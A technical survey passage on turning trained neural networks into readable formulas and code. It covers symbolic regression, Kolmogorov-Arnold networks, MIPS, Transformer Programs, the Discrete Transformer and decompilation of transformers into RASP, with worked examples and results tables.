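This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. But a force in a plane has two components and the message has 100, so the network can spread the force over many of them. To prevent this, the researchers put an L1 penalty on the messages, like the one on a sparse autoencoder's latents:

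loss = average error in acceleration + 0.01 · average of Σ |message components|

Cranmer and colleagues also argue that the components that stay active should represent forces. Ignoring mass for simplicity, suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbors. With one neighbor, φᵛ(message) must equal that neighbor's force. With two, φᵛ(message 1 + message 2) must equal the sum of the two forces, which is φᵛ(message 1) + φᵛ(message 2). So φᵛ must be linear in the messages. If a message has exactly as many components as a force, φᵛ is also invertible, and each message component is a weighted sum of force components.

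In one simulation, springs with a natural length of 1 joined particles in a plane. Symbolic regression on the largest message component gave

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along each axis and r is the total distance. Apart from small errors, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). It is zero at r = 1, where a spring exerts no force. For two particles lined up along the x axis, it is 0.6 at r = 2 and 1.2 at r = 3, so it grows in proportion to the stretch, as a spring's force does. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 show the direction along which this component measures the force.

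The search returns its best formula at each level of complexity, roughly the number of symbols in it, and the researchers have to choose one. For a force that falls off as 1/r, the candidates included these, where m₂ is the other particle's mass:

| Formula | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.47 |
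| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest proportional drop in error per added unit of complexity. This is the third formula, which has the correct form.

They tested four force laws in two and three dimensions, making eight cases. With 100 unpenalized message components, they recovered the law in none of the cases. With the L1 penalty they recovered it in six, and with messages limited to two or three components they recovered it in all eight. Setting this limit requires knowing the dimension of the force in advance, whereas using the penalty doesn't.

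The L1 penalty failed in both cases with electric charges. In the three-dimensional case, the L1 network predicted accelerations slightly better than the network with short messages. Yet weighted sums of the force components explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its main message components, compared with 98 percent for the short messages. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that the network's parts match those of the law.

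The method also produced a previously unknown formula. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict the density of matter around clumps of dark matter, called halos, in a simulated universe. Only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

They then repeated the process without the densest fifth of the halos and tested on those:

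| Average error | Halos used for training | Densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula generalizes to new data much better than the network does, which is a success for astronomers. But it also means that the formula doesn't accurately describe the network, since the two diverge on dense halos. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs.

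Researchers now use symbolic regression as one step in larger methods. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues applied PySR, Cranmer's open-source symbolic regression program, to small parts of a transformer they had designed for the purpose.

### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) make symbolic regression easier by using only functions of one variable. In an MLP, each connection multiplies its input by a weight. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, and each node adds up the results:

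node j = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents each curve mainly with a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. A person can plot each curve, unlike a function with ten inputs, and may recognize it as a sine or a parabola.

The toy target exp(sin(πx) + y²) shows how a trained KAN becomes a formula. The KAN needs only three curves to represent it, one for sin(πx), one for y² and one for the exponential of their sum. If we start with five middle nodes, the network has 10 curves into them and 5 out.

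The first step is to train with a sparsity penalty, which *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives as

penalty = λ(μ₁ · total size of the curves + μ₂ · entropy of their shares)

A curve's size is its average magnitude over the data, and its share is its size divided by the total for its layer. The entropy is −Σ p log p over the shares p. It is 1.39 for four curves of equal size, but 0.17 if one has a share of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. The first term shrinks every curve, and the entropy term concentrates the computation in a few.

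The second step is pruning. A node's incoming score is the size of the largest curve leading into it, and its outgoing score is the size of the largest curve leading out. If either score is small, the node contributes little and can be removed. In the ideal case, one middle node remains, with two curves leading in and one leading out.

The last step is to replace each curve with a named function, adjusting its scale and offset to fit. The constants may differ from those in the target. If the middle node holds sin(πx) + y² + 0.7, the last curve will be about 0.5 times the exponential, which cancels the effect of the added 0.7.

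Choosing the named function is less certain. Between −1 and 1, 200(1 − cos(0.1y)) differs from y² by less than 0.001, so either could replace the second curve. At y = 30, however, the cosine formula gives 398 and y² gives 900. A good fit on the data therefore doesn't determine the formula, and someone has to prefer the simpler function.

### Objections to KANs and later results

In an early abstract, Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability. Their February 2025 revision limits this claim to small-scale tasks in AI and science.

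Critics object that KANs aren't really a new kind of network. A spline is a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, so a KAN layer is equivalent to applying those functions to every input and multiplying the results by an ordinary weight matrix. Liu and colleagues call KANs "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs". Each connection also needs several parameters instead of one, about eight for cubic splines on five intervals, so a KAN has to be much narrower than an MLP to have the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues say that KANs can usually be much narrower.

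Another dispute concerns the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data or parameters needed as inputs are added. Liu and colleagues prove that a KAN's error falls at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With cubic splines, doubling the number of intervals reduces the bound on the error 16-fold. But the proof assumes that the target is a composition of smooth one-variable functions with the same structure as the network, and the bound contains a constant that can depend on the number of inputs. Critics reply that an MLP could exploit the same structure. The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, after which the networks are named, guarantees that any continuous function on a bounded domain can be built from sums and one-variable functions, but it doesn't settle the dispute because those functions may be too jagged to learn.

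Later work has concentrated on making the formulas easier to extract. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that an L1 penalty with the Adam optimizer usually shrinks coefficients without making them exactly zero. It instead gives each connection a set of named functions along with the usual spline, and learns on-off gates that select among them, so the formula is chosen during training rather than in a separate fit at the end.

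*Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026) implements the curves in analog hardware and uses the same toy target. Pruning freed a substantial part of the hardware and preserved the main structure of the function, with some loss of accuracy. Results on larger problems are mixed. *KAA* (2025) describes KANs as remarkably successful at symbolic regression, but notes that good performance in practical applications can be hard to achieve.

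### From hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) introduced MIPS, which automatically turns a recurrent network into a Python program. Unlike L*, it uses the network's hidden states to build the program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights give the same outputs, because we can replace the state h with Ah for any invertible matrix A and adjust the weights to compensate. If f is linear apart from a constant offset, MIPS chooses a version in which the parts of the state interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step contains constants such as 198 and 483, while the program extracted with it stores the last five numbers in five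 variables and adds them.

MIPS next makes the hidden states discrete. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters, which MIPS labels with two bits. Other networks store integers on a stretched and shifted grid. For example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

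Once the states are bits or integers, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them. For binary addition, the central lines of the program are

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry, and ^ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If both digits are 1 and there is no carry, the output is 0 and the new carry is 1. This is the method children learn for adding on paper, but in base 2.

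Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that this code adds binary numbers correctly in general, not just on the test set. The proof doesn't cover the network, whose continuous states could drift on long inputs. Still, the code is better evidence about mechanism than an L* automaton, because its variables correspond to positions in the network's state space. The code doesn't explain how the layers inside f compute each update.

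### Where MIPS succeeds and fails

The researchers tested MIPS on 62 tasks, all of which a recurrent network had learned perfectly. MIPS produced a correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when tested in January 2024, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11.

The comparison is weak evidence about current language models, and the two methods also had different information. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts, each based on a pair of ten-number lists, whereas the recurrent networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know only whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model couldn't.

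Several of the failures are close relatives of successes:

| MIPS solved | MIPS did not solve |
|---|---|
| Adding numbers in base 2 | Adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
| Whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s | The same for the last four bits |
| Running sum modulo 3 | Running sum modulo 4 to 8 |
| Sum of the last seven numbers | Largest number so far |
| Motion under gravity or a spring | Motion in a magnetic field |

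The search over labels may explain the failure on four bits. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways for three bits but 16!, or about 21 trillion, for four.

Michaud and colleagues describe two other causes of failure. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the lookup table, so no short formula fits it exactly, though a person could often still see the pattern. Other networks use continuous values, so there are no clusters to find. This happened in the tasks that require finding the most frequent number, which a RASP program can do in three lines.

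### What a readable network needs

All the successful extractions recovered a short rule involving a small state or a few variables: an automaton with about ten states, a force with up to three components, a KAN with three curves, or a program with a few integers or bits. Extraction failed for email addresses and base-3 addition, even though both have simple rules and the networks made no errors on their tests. A short rule for the task is therefore not enough, because the network also has to store the relevant quantities separately enough for a search to find them.

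Cranmer and colleagues encourage this with a penalty on messages, Liu and colleagues with a penalty on curves, and Michaud and colleagues by choosing the smallest network that works. All three intervene before or during training, so their results don't show that the same tools would work on a network trained only for performance.

Extraction has begun to move beyond recurrent networks with discrete states. Zhang and colleagues report that their Discrete Transformer, in which each arithmetic unit takes only a few numbers as input, does about as well as MIPS on the tasks both can attempt and also handles continuous intermediate values.

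## Transformers designed to be converted into code

MIPS succeeds only if a trained network happens to store its state in separate clusters or on a regular grid. Other researchers restrict the design of a transformer so that whatever it learns corresponds to a program. Smolensky and colleagues built a transformer in which every connection has a known function, but they wrote its program by hand and compiled it into the weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained theirs on data and then converted it into Python.

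### Named variables and matching rules

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to a shared residual stream, where features can overlap. A Transformer Program gives each output its own block of channels, and each block holds one named variable. The stream starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions`, and every attention head and MLP appends another. A variable with ten possible values takes up ten channels, with one set to 1 and the others to 0. If every variable has ten possible values, a model with two attention heads and no MLPs ends up with four variables in 40 channels.

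An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It learns a table that maps each possible query value to one key value. Each position then attends to the nearest position with the matching key, or to the first token if there is no match, and copies that position's value. Because the head copies from one position instead of averaging over several, its output is also a discrete variable.

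Copying isn't enough for counting, so a second kind of head adds up the numbers at all the matching positions. If each number is 1, the sum is the number of matches.

Each MLP reads two variables and produces a third. Two variables with 16 values each have only 256 combinations, so a computer can run the trained MLP on every combination and replace the MLP with a lookup table. Only the last step, a linear classifier, stays continuous. It scores each possible answer by adding up learned weights for the current values of all the variables, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

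### Reading a trained model as Python

Friedman and colleagues trained the 40-channel model on alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a. The model has to output the number that followed the final letter when it last appeared, which is 1 here. It got every test sequence right. This is its program, with shorter names and only some of the branches:

```
def match_1(query_position, key_position):
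    if query_position == 2: return key_position == 1
    if query_position == 3: return key_position == 2
    ...
previous = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, match_1), tokens)

def match_2(token, previous):
    if token == "a": return previous == "a"
    if token == "b": return previous == "b"
    ...
answer = aggregate(select_closest(previous, tokens, match_2), tokens)
```

The first head copies the preceding token, so each number gets a record of the letter before it. The second head matches the final a to the position whose record is a, and copies the 1 from there. Researchers have also found this induction-head pattern in ordinary transformers.

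The full code gets a perfect test score despite an error at position 9, where the first head copies from position 0 instead of position 8. The error is harmless because position 9 always holds the final letter and the second head needs only the records of the numbers.

The program computes the same function as the trained model once all the model's choices are discrete, and every variable in the code is a known block of the residual stream. This avoids the main doubt about pruned circuits, which is whether they describe the original computation. The program may still be incorrect or too hard for a person to follow.

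### Training with a falling temperature

Gradient descent can't directly choose which variable a head reads, because the choice changes in jumps. Friedman and colleagues use a method called Gumbel-softmax. Training gives each available variable a score φᵢ, adds random noise gᵢ and computes

weightᵢ = softmax over i of ((φᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

where τ is the temperature. During training, the head reads a mixture of the variables in these proportions. The noise means that variables with lower scores sometimes come out on top, so training keeps trying them. The matching tables and the attention itself work the same way.

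Suppose three variables have scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 after noise is added. At temperature τ = 3, their weights are almost even, at 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. At τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95, 0.05 and nearly 0. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, then keep only the option with the highest score.

Gumbel-softmax uses the same smooth function on the forward and backward passes, unlike a surrogate gradient, so its gradients are correct for the model being trained. But that model blends many programs, and a solution that depends on the blend can fail when the model is reduced to a single program.

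### Accuracy against ordinary transformers

Transformer Programs got more than 99 percent of output tokens right on five of the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues used to introduce RASP. They got 98.4 percent on the double histogram, which involves counting, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does, but only 75.7 percent on ranking tokens by frequency. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for matching brackets.

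Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the Transformer Programs fell further. In the hardest case, they were more than 50 percentage points behind.

The gap was smaller on language tasks. To keep the variables discrete, the model represents each word by several learned categories, each with 32 or 64 possible values. The baseline uses only word frequencies or each word's most common label:

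| Task | Baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organizations (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Topic of a question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative movie review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Topic of a news article | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

F1 combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and the other scores are percentages. All the models were small. The baseline does about as well as either transformer on the movie-review and subjectivity tasks, so these are weak tests of the architecture. The first two tasks depend more on context, and the Transformer Program scored higher than the other transformer on one of them and lower on the other.

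The name-finding program is partly readable. One head copies a category from the previous word, and a category containing "at" and "In" raises the score for a place. But that category also contains "Saturday" and "match", so it has no simple name even though the code is exact.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed both the training method and the attention heads. As the temperature falls, training gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is Correia and colleagues' attention function with α = 2. Sparsemax can give an option a weight of exactly zero, so training first explores many options and later drops the weak ones.

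Their heads can also mix the all-or-nothing matching rule with a continuous score for each query-key pair, depending on how uncertain the match is. A third change adds position information to the values in the counting heads, so equal numbers at different positions can be distinguished.

Accuracy rose from 66.8 to 91.8 percent on the double histogram task and from 76.4 to 80.8 percent on frequency ranking. On the other tasks, both versions were already close to their limit. The programs were also 5 to 33 percent shorter, although Friedman and colleagues had expected continuous scores to make the code longer, since it would have to rank all the possible keys for each query.

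The double-histogram gain is hard to interpret because Lai-Dang and colleagues' baseline and improved version both scored far below the 98.4 percent that Friedman and colleagues had reported with the original method. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke later implemented the changes themselves and tested them on frequency ranking in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (2026). Average token accuracy fell from 81.8 to 65.0 percent. Their implementation may differ from Lai-Dang and colleagues', but the improvement doesn't seem to carry over easily.

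### Pointers and small formulas

Transformer Programs work with categories and bounded counts, whereas the Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues works with numbers of any kind. Each variable in its residual stream is a single number, such as a bit or a height in meters.

An attention head picks one variable for its queries and one for its keys. It turns each number into a vector so that a dot product can compare queries with keys, and adds a learned bias that depends on the distance between positions. As the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, the head settles on one position and copies its number unchanged, so it acts as a pointer. Tiny networks called sub-MLPs do the arithmetic, each reading two variables and outputting one number. The model's answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

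The researchers extract code from the heads and the sub-MLPs separately. For each head, they test whether it always points a fixed number of positions back, or always points to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They found that the heads that fit neither description had negligible or redundant outputs. For each sub-MLP, they run symbolic regression on its recorded inputs and outputs. An algorithm then starts from the variables with the largest weights in the final sum and works backward, replacing each variable with its code until only the input remains.

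### A two-bit example

One task is to compute the parity of the current bit x and the previous bit y, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In the extracted program, two heads both copy the previous bit, so V1 = V2 = y. The rest of the program is

V3 = 3.57(V1 − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56V3 + 0.17x + 0.10V2 + 0.07V1

Multiplying out the first line gives

V3 = 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01

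In the output, the coefficient of xy is −0.56 × 3.57 = −2.00. The coefficient of x is 0.56 × 1.46 + 0.17 = 0.99, and the coefficient of y is 0.56 × 1.46 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.99. The whole program is therefore

output = 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

Zhang and colleagues print the constants to two decimal places, and within that precision the output is x + y − 2xy. The printed program gives 0.006 if both bits are 0, 0.995 if only one is 1, and −0.014 if both are 1, so rounding to the nearest integer gives the right answer for every input.

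The simplified formula provides little evidence about the mechanism, however. Any function of two bits can be written in exactly one way as a + bx + cy + dxy, so every network that solves this task would give the same formula in that form. The sub-MLP adds up neurons with a nonlinearity such as ReLU rather than multiplying its inputs, and symbolic regression finds a product that matches its output on the four pairs of bits the sub-MLP receives. The formula is a fit, unlike a lookup table in a Transformer Program, which copies the MLP exactly. The evidence about the mechanism is in the longer code, which shows where each number comes from and that one head is redundant.

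### Which tasks the Discrete Transformer solved

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the extracted programs perfectly solved 20 of 24 tasks with integer answers, while MIPS had solved 21. On five further tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, the typical error was below 0.01.

The four imperfect programs seem to come from networks that hadn't fully learned the task:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Network's training loss | Program's mean squared error |
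|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 112 | 112 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

The programs' errors are about as large as the networks' own, so training failed and extraction reproduced the failure.

The researchers left out tasks whose rules their symbolic regression operators can't express, such as checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome. MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks in its own benchmark, and the comparison omits most of those.

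The Discrete Transformer also has an advantage on tasks with a running state, because its own earlier answers are part of its input. To compute a running sum modulo 3, it needs only its previous answer and the next number, which one head fetches from nine positions back. The recurrent networks that MIPS uses must instead keep the sum in their hidden state.

The architecture influences which algorithm the model learns. When the task is to output the larger of the last two numbers, x and y, the usual program computes y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the sub-MLPs, the model instead learned a head that attends to the larger number and copies it. Both programs are correct, so researchers can partly choose the form of the program by choosing the model's components.

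### Testing whether accurate programs are correct

Lee and colleagues examined how much a high accuracy score guarantees. They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs, covering nine tasks, 48 model sizes and five random seeds. Earlier studies had measured accuracy as the share of output tokens that are correct, so a program that makes one mistake in every eight-token answer would score 87.5 percent without ever getting a complete answer right.

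The researchers therefore also counted complete answers. They searched for errors outside the test samples, either by running every possible input up to some length or by translating the program into logical constraints for Z3, an automated solver. They accepted an error found by Z3 only if the Python program reproduced it.

After the first round, they changed the training data or the models for several tasks. The table gives the best program they selected in each round:

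| Task | Tokens right, first round | Complete answers right, first round | Complete answers right, final round | Error found in final program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% | No |
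| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | Yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% | Yes |

Some test sets changed between rounds, so the two columns of complete answers aren't strictly comparable. Two-thirds of the final programs had an error. The reversal program turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3, and the addition program gave 31 for 19 + 22.

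The first histogram and sorting programs had errors too, despite their perfect test scores. The histogram program should replace each token with the number of times it occurs, but given seven copies of the token 4, it output 6 at every position. The code shows that an attention head correctly counts seven copies, but the classifier has no label for 7 because no training example had 7 as an answer.

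Lee and colleagues used this diagnosis to repair the model, adding training examples with counts of six and seven and retraining with five seeds. All five models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. A similar repair for sorting was much less reliable. After about 30 exploratory runs, the researchers had one model that sorted every possible input correctly, but the models trained from the other four seeds with the same recipe still made mistakes.

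### Following one error through 2,000 lines

The frequency-ranking programs show how little a person may learn from exact code. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the first program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position. One head had correctly counted four 4s, and the classifier multiplied this count by a learned weight for each answer:

| | Score for 3 (right) | Score for 4 (wrong) |
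|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| Effect of this count | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The code before the classifier consists of discrete rules, but the decision depends on a sum of real-valued weights. The researchers retrained a larger model with more tied counts in its data, and the new program returned 4, 1, 1. A correct count again tipped the sum toward the wrong answer.

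Each of these programs has 96 attention heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes, but they didn't recover either program's ranking algorithm. Friedman and colleagues had already suggested reading the programs for complex tasks as collections of separate rules rather than as one algorithm.

Such programs can be checked automatically only for short inputs. Z3 took about 100 minutes to check a double-histogram program on inputs of six tokens, and hadn't finished after eight hours on inputs of seven. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 seven-token inputs. With a language model's 50,000-token vocabulary, there would be 125 trillion inputs of just three tokens.

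### What the constraints cost

The guarantee that the code matches the model applies only after the choices become discrete, and accuracy can drop sharply at that point. Partway through one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the blended model got 90.5 percent of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2 percent. Letting the temperature fall to its final value gave 56.1 percent. On the double histogram, all five seeds passed 99.8 percent while their choices were still soft, but the final programs scored between 32 and 100 percent.

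Lowering the temperature more slowly sometimes helps. With an oversized Discrete Transformer, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error on a spring-motion task from 0.004 to 0.000002 by spreading the decrease over 50 passes through the data instead of 25.

Training can also miss a program that the architecture can express. Reversing a string takes two layers with one head each, which find the length, subtract the current position and copy the token at the resulting position. On strings of up to 16 tokens, Friedman and colleagues' training reached only about 24 percent accuracy. They then set the heads' variables and matching tables and the MLP's inputs by hand, and trained the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9 percent in two runs and 81 percent in a third. When they let training choose the variables for the second head, accuracy fell to about 20 percent or less, so the main difficulty is finding the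 right attention pattern.

The Discrete Transformer has the same problem with the parity of three bits. Two layers of two-input sub-MLPs could compute it by first combining two bits and then combining the result with the third. The model didn't learn to do this, and its typical error of 0.47 was hardly better than that of always answering 0.5. It succeeded with three-input sub-MLPs. But more inputs make the formulas harder to find, and with four inputs the extracted programs became less accurate on two other tasks.

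Other computations can be expressed only with many layers or large lookup tables. In a Transformer Program, each query value matches a single key value, so a head can't easily select all the smaller numbers the way the RASP sorting program does. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several matches, which gave similar accuracy but made the programs harder to understand. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand to see what the existing rules require. Their addition program needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers. Their frequency-ranking program uses a lookup table with roughly Nⱽ entries, where N is the input length and V is the number of different tokens. The table has about 260,000 entries when N = 8 and V = 6, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ when both are 16. More efficient programs may exist.

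The models that train best often have more heads than the task needs, which lengthens the code. Friedman and colleagues' best reversal program has 1,893 lines, or 713 after unused code is automatically removed. Zhang and colleagues' program for adding the last two numbers has 22 lines when it comes from a small model but up to 123 from a large one, because several heads copy the same number. After they added an L1 penalty on the weights of the final sum, one such program shrank from 78 lines to 22 with almost no loss of accuracy.

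A penalty works well on duplicate heads, but the extra heads in a Transformer Program may each contribute something different. In one sorting program with more than 99 percent accuracy, a head looks for a 1 when the program is filling the first two places and for a 4 when it is filling the next four. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in those first places. A person can understand that rule in seconds, but the program sorts by adding up the effects of many such rules, and deleting some of them would probably make it sort worse.

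## Decompiling ordinary transformers into RASP programs

Researchers can convert the models in the previous section into code because they restricted what those models could learn. Ordinary transformers are trained without such restrictions, so decompiling one means recovering a readable program from weights that were not constrained to form one.

### Compiling a program and undoing it

Going from program to weights is easier. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, represents a RASP program as a graph of operations and lists every value each variable can take. For each operation, it builds an attention head or an MLP from hand-designed parts. It then assigns these heads and MLPs to layers and assembles the weight matrices.

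Each variable gets its own channels in the residual stream. One example program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". Of the compiled model's 14 channels, 12 hold the input, one marks each "x" with a 1, and the last holds the share. For the input x, a, c, x, the last channel holds 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so someone who knows the labels can follow the computation in the activations.

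Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second model to undo the compilation. Such a model needs many examples of weights paired with descriptions, and hardly any exist for ordinary networks. The forum post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that this shortage can be avoided by starting with the descriptions and making the transformers from them. Thurnherr and Riesen generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler, an adaptation of OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper, takes in the weight matrices and writes the program one piece at a time.

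They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, the decompiler predicted each piece with the correct program up to that point as a guide. In the other, it had only its own earlier output:

| Decompiled program | Guided by the correct program | Working from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |
| Runs without an error | 60% | 91% |

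The right-hand column shows the realistic test, because someone who already has the correct program doesn't need a decompiler. The figures in the paper's abstract, more than 30 percent exact recovery and more than 70 percent functional equivalence, come from different columns.

Good results on compiled models don't carry over to trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns, whereas ordinary training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. The decompiler is also about 1,000 times larger than the models it decompiles. Even when its output is correct, a person can need several minutes to work out what a program of 5 to 12 lines does.

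Making the compiled models more realistic might help, but it can also make the source program a less accurate description of the model. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of compiled models with a trained matrix and froze all the other weights. The "x"-counting model still worked with 6 channels instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using one channel per position, so the source program no longer described it exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a newer method that gives compiled models the same distribution of weights as trained ones. The two RASP benchmarks it describes contain 121 and 86 programs, far fewer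 than the half million Thurnherr and Riesen used.

### Rewriting the whole transformer

Huang and colleagues first rewrite a trained transformer as a program that computes the same thing, then remove as much of the program as they can. They don't need examples of correct programs to do this.

The program is in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). In the original RASP, *select* marks each pair of positions with a yes or a no. In D-RASP it gives each pair a score, and *aggregate* passes the scores through a softmax, as an attention head does. The program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which are lists with a single 1 that marks the current token or position. The residual stream before the first layer is

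stream = E · token + P · pos

where E and P are the model's embedding matrices. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying one such sum by another, which gives four products. The one that compares tokens with tokens is

token(i)ᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) token(j)

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The product in parentheses is a table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token, so a person can look up how strongly a 14 attends to a 23. The table is the same size whether the stream has 16 channels or 256. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually had one formula per channel, and a single channel often has no meaning of its own.

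The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of the tokens and an average of the positions. Both become new variables, and the next layer again splits its computations by variable. Each variable therefore stands for one path through the network, such as "the token, moved by a head in layer 1 and then by a head in layer 3".

Layer normalization makes it hard to separate the contributions of different paths because it divides the stream by a number that depends on everything in it. If the divisor were always 5, (a + b)/5 would split into a/5 + b/5, and each path's contribution could be computed separately. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a trained constant and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer does.

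The exact program is far too long to read. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every variable, so a layer's attention multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP by input then doubles the number. Over four layers, the count goes from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The heads in the fourth layer compare every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach them, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, *select* operations. The full program for a model of this size has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model.

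### Cutting the program down

To prune the program, Huang and colleagues put a gate on every connection and train the gates to minimize

objective = KL(original, pruned) + λ · (expected number of connections kept)

A closed gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant, which the algorithm also learns. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then split only the remaining connections into paths and prune again, and finally prune the query-key comparisons.

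They then try to name the remaining operations. They refit each MLP as a sum of smaller single-input MLPs and test whether a simple function from a fixed list can replace it, such as "keep the largest entry and set the rest to zero". For the tables, the list includes patterns such as "key equals query" and "key is one position before query". They accept a replacement for an MLP if match accuracy stays at least 90 percent, and a replacement for a table if it preserves at least 95 percent of the pruned program's match accuracy.

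In the published programs, named functions replaced 34 percent of the *select* tables, 30 percent of the tables that produce the output and 19 percent of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from a heatmap or from sample inputs and outputs.

Different values of λ give programs of different lengths. Decompilation succeeds if at least one program has a match accuracy of 90 percent or more, and the researchers report the shortest program that meets this threshold. A match requires the program to agree with the model at every position of the answer. The successful programs had an average match accuracy of 95 percent.

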